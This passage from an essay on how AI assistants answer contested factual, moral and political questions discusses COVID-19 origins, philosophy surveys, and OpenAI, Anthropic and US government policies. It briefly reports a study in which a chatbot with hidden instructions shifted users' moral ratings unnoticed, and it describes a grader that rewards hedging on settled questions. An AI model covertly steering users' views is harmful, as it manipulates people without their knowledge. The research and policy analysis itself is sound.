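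If a user asks for a number, the model can report the survey's 77% as a finding about 168 people. If it adds its own estimate, it should label it as such and say "about three in four", because the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure. Nobody can check that estimate until the question is settled, but a developer can test whether the model's estimates are calibrated in general by using questions that were open when its training data ended and have since been settled.

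The answer should also include what evidence would change it. The US agencies estimated that the virus's immediate ancestor would be more than 99% similar to it. Finding such a virus in a farm animal's stored blood from 2019 would make the case for spillover very strong. If it turned up in a Wuhan laboratory's records from before the outbreak, most people would probably accept a leak. Another official statement without new data should change very little. Including this helps users judge later news for themselves, and it guides searches by a model whose stored knowledge is old.

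### A weak answer and a good one

Suppose a user asks, "Where did COVID-19 come from?" A weak answer might be:

> "Scientists are divided about the origin of COVID-19. Many reports say that it spread from animals at a market in Wuhan, but the FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA have concluded that it leaked from a laboratory. We may never know which theory is true."

A good one might be:

> "Nobody has established how the pandemic began, but the published scientific evidence favours an animal source. Many of the first known patients, in Wuhan in December 2019, had a link to one market or lived near it. Swabs from its stalls contained the virus, along with genetic material from wild animals that can catch it. In 2025 the World Health Organization's experts called an animal source the best-supported explanation, though nobody has found the infected animal. They could not rule out a laboratory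 accident, because China has not released the records they asked for. US intelligence agencies are divided. The FBI favours an accident with moderate confidence, the CIA and the Energy Department with low confidence. In 2023, four other agencies favoured an animal source. A nearly identical virus in an animal sample from 2019, or in a Wuhan laboratory's earlier records, could settle the question."

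A good answer starts with the state of the evidence, so the user knows how much support the dissenting views have before reading about them. Starting with a division among scientists is weaker because it suggests two groups of similar size.

When an answer cites "many reports", the user may judge the claim by the number of reports, even though many of them may rest on the same few studies. The good answer describes the evidence itself, the patients and the swabs, which a sceptical user can look up.

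The sentence about the three agencies says they "have concluded", which omits their confidence levels, and it leaves out the agencies that favour an animal source. An answer that corrected only the first mistake would still leave the user thinking that American intelligence agencies agreed.

A good answer about the origin of COVID-19 explains that the natural-origin camp lacks an infected animal and the lab-leak camp lacks laboratory records that China has not released. It ends with findings that could settle the question. "We may never know" is true, but it doesn't tell the reader what evidence is missing.

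The good answer is about three times as long, but if a user wants one sentence, the model could say that the origin is unproven, that the scientific evidence favours an animal source and that nobody has ruled out a laboratory accident.

### When the consensus is wrong

Critics of this approach can point to times when most experts were wrong. In the early 1980s, doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was the main cause, and they met years of disbelief before winning a Nobel Prize in 2005. Critics can also cite a February 2020 statement in The Lancet, in which 27 scientists condemned suggestions that COVID-19 had a non-natural origin as conspiracy theories. An assistant that deferred to them would have used the same label for a possibility that the WHO's experts could not rule out five years later.

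But that assistant would have been counting signatures, and 27 names under one statement are much closer to one report than to 27 independent ones. In February 2020, nobody had yet analysed the evidence from the market in any depth. An assistant that looked at the basis for the statement would have said that scientists favoured a natural origin on early and limited evidence.

With ulcers, the same approach would have put the wrong answer first for several years. A good answer in 1985 would have said that most doctors blamed acid and stress, that two Australian researchers had found a bacterium in patients' stomachs, and that antibiotic trials would show who was right. Someone who read that answer would have been better informed than most patients at the time, and the answer would have changed as the trial results came in.

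Giving every dissenting view equal weight does more harm than favoring the consensus. Suppose the consensus is right on 95 of 100 scientific questions. An assistant that states each consensus view with 95% confidence is wrong on five questions, but it is calibrated. An assistant that presents every question as evenly contested is fairer to the dissenters who are right on those five, but it misleads users about the other 95.

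The critics' objection also keeps some force because students and researchers use assistants. If they all hear the same summary of expert opinion, their opinions will become less independent, and the next consensus will be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their views independently. An assistant can reduce this risk by giving a researcher the best argument against the majority view and describing the experiment that would test it.

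## Answering philosophical and moral questions

People who agree on all the facts about eating meat may still disagree about whether it is wrong, because they differ over how much a pig's suffering matters. No trial could settle that disagreement the way antibiotic trials settled the argument about stomach ulcers. A model can't start with the weight of evidence when it answers such a question, so it needs another basis for deciding what to say and how confident to sound.

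Some moral questions are settled. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that no assistant it tested refused to answer on Nazism. All condemned it almost without reservation, scoring at least 9.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, whether the user seemed neutral or sympathetic to it. The epistemic criterion supports these answers because nobody can reasonably defend Nazism, whereas informed people can reasonably disagree about eating meat.

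### Why a majority of philosophers settles less

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) argues that philosophers have not converged on answers to their big questions the way scientists and mathematicians have. He compares the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert posed in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

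Chalmers argues that proof and experiment can compel agreement, while philosophical argument usually can't. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly everyone accepts, but philosophers usually need at least one premise that an opponent can easily deny. For example, someone might argue that causing suffering for pleasure is wrong, that eating meat does this, and that eating meat is therefore wrong. A meat-eater can reply that the first premise holds only for human suffering, so the argument clarifies the disagreement but doesn't end it.

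Chalmers thinks philosophers agree on many smaller points, especially that certain theories are false. His example is the theory that knowledge is simply justified true belief. But in a later survey he helped run, 24% of the philosophers who answered a question about this theory accepted it or leaned towards it, so a model should be careful even with philosophy's standard examples of agreement.

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the results of that survey, which they carried out in late 2020. These are the answers to three of its 100 questions:

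| Question | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes (moral realism) 62%, no (anti-realism) 26%, other 12% |
| Is there a god? | No 67%, yes 19%, other 14% |
| What makes an action right? | Good character (virtue ethics) 37%, duties (deontology) 32%, results (consequentialism) 31%, other 18% |

(The questions are paraphrased, and respondents could choose more than one answer to the last.)

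Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. About 80% of them described themselves as working in the analytic tradition, which is dominant in English-speaking universities, and the survey included no questions from non-Western traditions. The majority views it reports are therefore those of one part of philosophy.

Deferring to specialists doesn't easily settle these questions. Among those who chose either theism or atheism, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion chose theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Specialists may know better arguments, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject, and the survey results fit either explanation. The order of the questions also affected the answers. One question asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Of those who took a side, either 89% or 78% chose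 to divert it, depending on whether a similar case came first.

Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that their survey results are a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophers' views tend to converge on it. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes persistent scepticism about settling philosophical beliefs by expert testimony. About 70% of respondents who chose either moral realism or anti-realism chose realism. A model that therefore reported "a 70% chance that morality is objective" would be treating the share of philosophers who hold a view as the probability that the view is true. The same method would put the probability that a god exists at 17% or 78%, depending on which philosophers the model counted.

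### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers have also asked how confident anyone should be when an equally capable person, with the same evidence, reaches a different conclusion. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, David Christensen gives the example of two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. When they have disagreed in the past, they have been right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other $45. On the *conciliatory view*, which Christensen favours, each should now think the two answers about equally likely. The friend who got $43 can't dismiss the other's answer on the grounds that $43 is right, since that is what they disagree about.

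On the *steadfast view*, people may often keep their original confidence when others disagree. Suppose two friends get different answers to a sum. One has checked it several times on paper and with a calculator, and the other claims to have done the same. Many philosophers think the first friend should barely lower their confidence, because it is more likely that something odd has happened to the other. Steadfast philosophers see disagreements in philosophy as closer to this case.

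Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects to giving both opinions equal weight. Suppose one person thinks a claim 80% likely, another thinks it 20% likely, and their shared evidence in fact supports 20%. If they split the difference, both end up at

(0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5

although only one of them had made a mistake. Worse, two people at 70% and 90% would settle on 80% even if the evidence supported only 30%. Kelly concludes that people should weigh the original evidence together with one another's opinions. The opinions still count. In another of his examples, a mathematician finds a valid proof, but one colleague after another independently judges it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is valid.

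Christensen replies that the conciliatory view explains only how to take account of another person's opinion. Following it doesn't make up for an earlier misreading of the evidence, so the pair who settle on 80% are still not fully rational.

The conciliatory view implies that a model should sound unsure about any question that divides well-informed people. On Kelly's view, it can sound surer if it has judged the arguments well, but a model that has judged them badly may sound just as sure, and a user often can't tell the difference. Kelly also accepts that someone who knows only the two opinions, but not the evidence, may reasonably take a position between them. So on either view, a model that has only collected opinions has no grounds for a firm verdict.

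Either view is harder to apply to moral questions than to dividing a bill. Two people who disagree about abortion probably disagree about many related questions, so there may be no neutral way to judge which of them is more reliable. Philosophers are also divided about the conciliatory view, so, as Christensen admits, the view gives its own supporters reason to doubt it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* defends the view but leaves open whether evidence of one's fallibility should change one's beliefs about the original question.

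A developer can't resolve this debate, but it is a reason for models to be tentative when they answer open philosophical questions. Models can be much more confident about who holds which view and which premise the sides dispute.

### Three policies on the model's own opinion

A model may lean towards one answer even when the question is open. Its developer can choose among three policies:

- *Silence*: the model describes the main views and doesn't say which it favours.
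- *Marked opinion*: it describes them, then gives its own view and labels it as such.
- *Advocacy*: it argues for the view it judges best supported.

The main case for silence is that one system advises very many people. Suppose 1,000 teachers each shift their pupils' opinions by two percentage points, in directions that vary at random. Most of the shifts cancel out, so the average opinion typically moves by only about 2/√1000 ≈ 0.06 points. A single assistant with the same influence would move all the pupils two points in the same direction.

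A shift of two points is realistic. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes an experiment in early 2024 in which people talked about politics with several models. Afterwards, people of all political leanings were up to two points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The experimenters did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but did tell them to include their "own subjective thoughts". The result is therefore stronger evidence against giving opinions marked as such than against giving balanced descriptions.

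Chatbots can shift moral judgements too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot with hidden instructions then tried to change some of the ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed for actions that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the influence.

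This was a small study of a chatbot built to persuade, so it shows what is possible rather than what ordinary assistants do. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been a better safeguard.

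Some users also seem to willingly let an AI make moral judgements for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which people repeatedly asked an AI whether their choices were acceptable, then adopted its verdicts without doing their own reasoning. Worries like these help explain why some developers have rules against steering users, such as the one that *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) quotes.

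The argument against silence is that a model that gives no opinion still influences people through which views it includes, which it puts first and which words it uses. *Crocodile Tears*, from Harvard's Ash Center, warns that models often reflect the values of educated, affluent Westerners while appearing neutral. Users can discount a labeled opinion more easily than a slant in a summary that seems neutral. Silence can also be unhelpful to someone who has read the arguments and wants to test a conclusion against another view.

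The main advantage of a marked opinion is its label, but labelling may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. A model's opinion may also depend on how the user phrases the question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared answers to questions that differed only in politically contested terms, much as "death tax" and "estate tax" do. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed models. If a model favours the side whose terms the user has used, labelling the answer as its opinion makes it look more considered than it is.

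Arguing for one side is right when a moral question is settled, because presenting both sides would be false balance. It is also reasonable when a user asks for the best case for one side, since the user has chosen the side. It is harder to justify on an open question. Defenders can say that an argued conclusion is easier to criticise than a list of views, and that philosophers write this way. But a philosopher's readers can usually find an equally prominent opponent, while people who use one assistant for everything may not look for one.

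On open questions, the best default is for the model to give the reasons for each view without offering its own opinion. If the user asks directly what it thinks, a brief opinion, labeled as such, is more honest than a claim to have no leaning. The model should give one only if its leaning stays the same when the question is phrased in the other side's words. Developers can test this in advance.

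### Whether an answer can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that none of these policies can make a model fully neutral. They give several reasons:

- Neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance.
- A position halfway between left and right is still a political position.
- Taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger.
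- Nobody can fully check neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
- Models learn from biased text, and their answers vary, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a slanted answer to an individual user.

The point about tolerance correctly shows that a neutral answer rests on values, but this is a limited objection because most people on both sides of a dispute may share those values. The point about inaction is more serious. If most of what people read favours one side, a model that declines to discuss the subject leaves that advantage in place. This is a good objection to refusing, but a weaker one to describing both views well, because a good description informs readers about the less familiar side.

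Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and compare ways for developers to approximate it. A model can refuse to answer, which is clear and treats both sides alike, but could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. It can avoid the question. Asked how much of a budget should go to schools, it might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18, which is safe but nearly useless. Even stating the current share could look like an endorsement of it. The model can present all the reasonable views, at the risk of a long answer and false balance. Or it can give a biased answer and label the bias.

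One suggestion is to let people choose among models with different leanings, which would reduce the influence of any one system. But people tend to prefer models that agree with them, so each person might hear only one side.

The impossibility argument rules out a perfectly neutral answer, but some answers are still fairer than others. For example, explaining why some thoughtful people eat meat and others don't is fairer than saying "Some people care about animals and others don't." Developers can aim for fairer answers without claiming to have no values of their own.

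### Describing a view fairly

A fair description gives each view in its strongest form. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". A defender of eating meat, for example, might argue that animals lack the kind of interests that give people a right to life, and that farmers can raise and kill them without cruelty, which is a stronger case than that meat tastes good.

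The description should also use terms that people who hold the view would accept. Meat eaters would not accept "supports animal slavery", nor would vegans accept "puts animals before people". Where each side has its own name for something, the model can use a plain description or give both names. For example, writing "opponents of abortion, who call themselves pro-life" would avoid the problem with Grokipedia's sentence about Mike DeWine.

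The user also needs to know where the two sides disagree. Listing each side's arguments can leave this unclear, because the arguments may address different questions. Vegans and meat-eaters, for example, may agree that factory farms cause suffering but disagree about whether killing an animal painlessly wrongs it. An answer that identifies this disagreement helps the user see which question to think about.

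The model should separate facts from values. Whether pigs feel pain is a factual question that the model should answer from the evidence, while how much their pain matters is a question of value. Stray and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of neutrality, which includes questions such as whether to tax carbon but leaves out whether the climate is changing. A model that mixes the two may present a value judgement as a finding, or a finding as one side's opinion.

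One way to check a description of a view is to consider whether the view's supporters would recognise their own position and reasons in it (the *recognition test*). The model can roughly apply this test by considering how an informed supporter would want to correct the description, but showing it to real supporters is a much better check.

Stray and colleagues provide evidence that answers can satisfy both sides. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. Balanced answers had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than five percentage points, and was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that argued for their own side. Liberals approved of the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and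 Llama more than conservatives did.

Approval is not quite the same as recognition. The researchers also asked whether each answer was fair and whether it included the participant's view, but people who approved of an answer tended to rate it highly on everything. A flattering description might win approval while leaving out a view's awkward consequences. Recognition also doesn't make a view true, since a flat-Earth believer can recognise a perfect summary of that position. The recognition test checks only whether a description is accurate, not how much support the view deserves.

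### Is morality objective?

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether morality is objective, and it retrieves an encyclopedia article with this opening sentence, invented here as an example:

> "Most philosophers accept that morality is objective, although sceptics deny that anything is really right or wrong."

The first half has some basis in the 2020 survey. In *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, the newsletter writer Joel Carini cites the same 62% and usefully corrects a common assumption by noting that 59% of atheist philosophers are moral realists too. But he also uses the majority as an argument for realism by describing philosophers as the people who have thought most carefully about the question. The 62% includes philosophers who only lean towards realism, and just 228 of the 1,785 respondents listed meta-ethics, the field that studies this question, as a specialism.

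The second half fails the recognition test. In a more detailed survey question, only 5% of respondents accepted or leaned towards error theory, the view that ordinary moral claims are all false. Another 11% favoured expressivism, which holds that moral statements express attitudes. An expressivist can condemn torture as firmly as anyone. A further 21% favoured constructivism, which holds that moral truths depend on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Whether that makes morality "objective" depends on what the user means by the word.

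The assistant can keep the figure from the article and replace the framing:

> "Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts, and no experiment is likely to settle the question. Moral realists think some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. They argue that torturing someone for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved, and that a society that abolishes slavery corrects a mistake. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. Many think morality comes from human attitudes or agreements, which they say explains why moral views vary so much without assuming facts that nobody can observe. Most of them still condemn torture. Both sides accept that societies disagree about morality, but they differ over whether this is a reason to doubt that there are moral facts. In a 2020 survey, mostly of philosophers in English-speaking countries, 62% favoured realism and 26%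 anti-realism, but this is weak evidence about which view is true."

The survey comes last because a reader who read it first might think the question was settled. With a scientific question, expert opinion belongs near the start because it usually reflects evidence the reader can't assess. Here the reader can follow the main arguments directly.

If the user then asks, "But what do you think?", the assistant might reply:

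> "I lean slightly towards realism, because I find the torture example hard to explain away. I'm not confident, and my leaning may partly reflect what I was trained on. An anti-realist would say the example shows only how strongly we feel about torture. If you find that convincing, you have a good reason to disagree with me."

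## Written rules and training for balanced answers

For a model to withhold its opinions, or label them as opinions when a user asks for them, its developer has to write down that policy and train the model to follow it. This can fail if the policy leaves hard cases undecided, or if the model learns a habit that only resembles the policy.

### OpenAI's default of objectivity

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, the main clause on contested subjects has the heading "Assume an objective point of view". It and the clauses around it treat different requests differently:

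| Request | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | Is the Earth flat? | Answer from reliable evidence, stressing the positions with the strongest scientific support |
| Moral question | Should euthanasia be legal? | Describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance |
| Question about a fundamental violation of human rights | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong |
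| Question with no valid opposing view | Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Answer plainly |
| Request to argue one side | Write an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys | Write it |

These distinctions largely follow the epistemic criterion, because informed people can reasonably disagree about euthanasia but nobody can reasonably defend slavery. The table has no row for open scientific questions such as the origin of COVID-19, so the model has to rely on a more general instruction to describe the significant views and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

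This is close to Wikipedia's due weight rule, but how widely a view is accepted may not match the evidence for it. Suppose 60% of a country's people believe that the virus leaked from a laboratory, while only a fifth of the relevant experts think a leak more likely than an animal source. The leak theory should get most of the space if public acceptance decides, but much less if expert opinion does. Wikipedia avoids this problem by ignoring public opinion, whereas OpenAI's clause doesn't say whose acceptance counts.

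According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the document on 18 August 2026 clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for contested subjects because users often build one side's claim into a question. If someone asks "Why did the CIA prove that COVID-19 came from a laboratory?", the model should first say that the CIA only leans toward that view, with low confidence, and then give the agency's reasons.

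OpenAI mostly wants its models to withhold their own opinions. A model asked whether it believes in affirmative action may reply that it has no opinions on the subject and offer to present several perspectives. If a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, it may flip an imaginary coin. The coin flip is openly arbitrary, but the claim to have no opinions is harder to defend. OpenAI also forbids its models to mislead users, and a model that favours one side however a question is phrased does have a leaning. "I'd rather not take a side on this" would be just as neutral and more accurate.

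A model can withhold its opinion without refusing to discuss the subject. OpenAI treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda of its own, since it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Fisher and colleagues make the same point about inaction. OpenAI also lets users ask for one-sided arguments, even for the claim that Stalin was a good leader, though its example answer begins by noting that his regime killed millions.

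### When a customer can change the default

OpenAI's rules make objectivity a default that a user or a company building a product on the model can override. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), this requires an explicit instruction. A model may adjust its tone to suit the conversation, but it should not drift towards a user's politics unless asked.

In one of OpenAI's examples of an override, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user of the company's product asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it says no and argues that the policy is itself racial discrimination. OpenAI counts this as correct behaviour, but admits that the user may not know about the instruction.

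The rules are stricter for ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. Other companies that customise ChatGPT must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions, and OpenAI has promised never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions. The same model can therefore give balanced answers in one app and argue for one side in another. Requiring companies to disclose instructions to argue for one side would remove most of the problem, because users who know about them can look for the other side elsewhere.

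### Who decides what is reliable and significant

Wikipedia's editors argue in public about which sources are reliable. OpenAI's clause relies on "reliable sources" and "significant views" but lists neither, so other people and systems decide which ones qualify. OpenAI's staff choose the rules and examples. People or programs that grade answers during training reward some sources and views over others. The finished model then applies what it learned to each new question, and nobody reviews most of those judgements.

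OpenAI describes the first stage as an open process within the company, in which any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also reports pilot studies in which about 1,000 members of the public reviewed rules and answers, though the company acknowledged that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A later round of public input led to changes in September 2025.

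The strongest objection to this approach is that choosing what to include already means taking a position. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* raises this objection with an example from the February 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook. When a user asks "Do Black lives matter?", the model should say yes. If the user then asks "Don't all lives matter?", it should agree, then add that people who rejected the premise of the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase. The reviewer complains that the answer never explains that premise, and expects people who use the phrase to resent the addition.

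The objection is correct, and it applies to encyclopedias and newspapers as well. How much it matters in practice depends on whether outsiders can challenge a choice. OpenAI argues that publishing its rules helps people tell intended behaviour from mistakes. Critics can quote the published rule and example, as TechRadar did, but they can't quote a grader's decision that one source was reliable and another was not. Wikipedia's talk pages are slow and sometimes unfair, but they let readers find out who rejected a source and why.

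### Anthropic's emphasis on equal treatment

Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts more weight on treating opposing sides alike. As Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reports, the company wants Claude to treat competing political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The instructions that Claude receives at the start of a conversation tell it to:

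- avoid offering political opinions that nobody asked for
- avoid persuasive rhetoric
- use neutral terms
- be able to pass the *Ideological Turing Test*, which means describing a view so well that its supporters would take the writer for one of their own

The Ideological Turing Test is a demanding version of the recognition test. A writer can pass the recognition test by summarising a view accurately as an outsider, but the Ideological Turing Test also checks whether the writer knows which arguments supporters find most convincing.

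A reader can judge whether one answer is objective by comparing it with the evidence, but judging equal treatment requires comparing two answers, such as essays for and against higher taxes, to see whether both received the same care. This test works well for questions of values. On a settled scientific question, it could require an equally deep and engaged defence of both sides, which is false balance. A developer therefore needs a separate rule for deciding which questions should get equal treatment.

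Roytburg also reports that Anthropic trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives" on politics. This protects people from being lectured, but it could leave a user's factual mistake uncorrected if the model treats correcting it as a political challenge. OpenAI, by contrast, wants an assistant that is willing to disagree respectfully and challenge a user's thinking. The two policies are compatible if the model corrects factual errors and leaves values alone, but this requires the model to distinguish factual claims from value judgments. For example, "Immigrants commit more crime" sounds political but contains a claim that statistics can test.

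In January 2026 Anthropic published a new *constitution*, a statement of the values and principles that guide Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI relies more on detailed rules and worked examples. It argues that a reader can test these by writing an answer to a realistic question and checking whether it breaks a rule. A principle such as "be fair" covers more situations, but two people can apply it sincerely and reach opposite results, as editors of Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article did with the site's neutrality rule.

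### The US government's two principles

Since July 2025, American companies have had another set of rules to consider. President Donald Trump signed an executive order that month on the AI models that federal agencies buy. White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but asserts an obligation not to buy ones that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Agencies follow more detailed guidance, Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets two requirements:

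- *Truth-seeking*: models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".
- *Ideological neutrality*: models must be nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

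The guidance directed agencies to change existing contracts where necessary and to update their own policies by 11 March 2026 (GovExec, 2025). Companies that want federal contracts must also measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

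On their own, the two principles are reasonable. A good answer about the origin of COVID-19 would admit uncertainty, as they require. The exception for judgements that the user can see is better than OpenAI's policy, because the federal rule would seem to prohibit a hidden instruction to oppose affirmative action but not a visible one.

Supporters present the rules as a way to make AI more trustworthy, and the order gives examples of what it is meant to stop. One model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races, which is a fault if opposing requests should be treated alike. In another example, a model claimed that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains almost the same case, where the only correct answer is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would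 be acceptable.

Critics think the government is deciding what counts as ideology. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compares the order to China's state-driven approach to AI and warns that it encourages companies to censor their chatbots. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump spoke of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models at the signing. A rule that names one side's ideas as the danger may lead companies to look for bias only on that side.

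The comparison with China goes too far if it implies equal control, since a company can refuse to sell to the American government and leave its model unchanged. But a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to change it for both. The more serious problem is who judges whether an answer is true. For example, an official who tests a model on the origin of COVID-19 works for a government that has already said the virus leaked from a laboratory. The wording of the first principle protects a model that reports the evidence and the uncertainty, but a cautious company may not want to risk a contract by relying on that protection.

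The second principle also depends heavily on the word "intentionally". A model that picked up a slant from its training text, as in Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state news, would not obviously break the principle, because no developer intended the slant. Measuring and disclosing bias is therefore more useful than asking about intent.

### Prompting for balance

The easiest way to apply a written rule is to put it in the *system prompt*, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can correct a bad instruction the same day.

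Instructions work best when they give the model a definite task. Cattan and colleagues got much better answers on conflicting opinions by asking a model to identify the kind of conflict first, whereas Khan and colleagues' general instruction not to favour any news source barely helped. "Be balanced" is just as general. A more definite instruction would be "Name the main groups that disagree, and state the fact or value they disagree about."

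A company that builds a product on a model usually writes its own system prompt, so a behaviour specified only in the developer's prompt can be lost. Long conversations can also contain a lot of text that steers the model away from that behaviour. Developers therefore also train the behaviour into the model.

### Training on written examples

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects questions with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. For an answer made up of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, training reduces

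loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Training on example answers teaches a model to predict their wording, regardless of what made the answers good. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 answers on abortion, gun control and similar subjects, each with a paragraph for either side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The model will learn this format, and may also learn to describe opposing views fairly. It may then use the same format to answer a question about whether vaccines cause autism, even though the evidence shows that they don't.

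Training sets should include questions that look controversial but have plain answers, along with open scientific questions where one side has more support. A training set made only of political disputes would teach the model to hedge on these questions too. OpenAI's rulebook includes an example about tall people and sports, with "Yes, of course they should!" as the good answer and "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" as the bad one.

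The examples also have to be good, and some of OpenAI's are weak. Its approved answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy lists benefits such as revenue for schools and hospitals, then risks such as lower investment and money moving abroad. Nothing in it is unfair. But it doesn't tell the user how large either effect is, or what the two sides disagree about. A better answer could add:

> "Much of the argument is about how far wealthy people would change their behaviour after a tax rise. The government would collect most of the expected money if they reported almost the same income, but much less if many of them moved their income or earned less. Economists can study how people would respond, but whether the wealthy ought to pay more is a separate question about fairness."

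This is no more partisan than OpenAI's version, and it gives the user a question to look up.

### Training with rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program trained to predict people's ratings, or another language model with written instructions. This suits balanced writing because the model doesn't need a perfect answer to copy. There are many good ways to describe a dispute, and people can often recognise a good description more easily than they can write one.

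Everything then depends on what the grader rewards. Suppose the grader gives up to five points for covering opposing views and up to five for accuracy. A user asks whether vaccines cause autism:

| Answer | Coverage | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some researchers see a link, while others disagree." | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| "No. Large studies have found no link." | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The misleading answer scores higher, so training will produce more like it. The developer wanted balance on open questions but has instead taught the model to hedge on settled ones. A grader could avoid this by first deciding which views are reasonable, then giving points only for covering those. The reward then depends on that decision, so a mistake in it will affect every answer on the subject.

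Graders can also pass on their own slant. Suppose 70 of 100 human raters lean the same way politically. They all give a balanced answer 7 out of 10. An answer that slightly favours the majority's side gets 8 from the 70 and 5 from the 30, for an average of

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1

so the slanted answer beats the balanced one, although no rater was trying to promote anything. Using the lower of the two groups' scores as the reward would reverse the result, with 7 for the balanced answer and 5 for the slanted one. The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected from liberals and conservatives are the sort of data this would need. The method gives each side a veto, however, so a developer should use it only for questions that are open. On a settled question, it would let people who reject the evidence lower the score of a correct answer.

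Replacing people with models doesn't remove the problem. Vlahos and colleagues had four models rate encyclopedia articles using the same definition of neutrality, and the models differed widely in how many they rated neutral. Two developers could therefore copy the same sentence from Wikipedia's policy into their graders' instructions and still train for quite different things. Before using a grader, a developer should test it on pairs of answers that differ only in which side they favour, and check that it takes off as many points for one slant as for the other.

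### Anthropic's character training

Roytburg reports that Anthropic has trained Claude to have even-handed traits since early 2024. This *character training* is meant to teach a general disposition that the model can apply to subjects nobody listed in advance.

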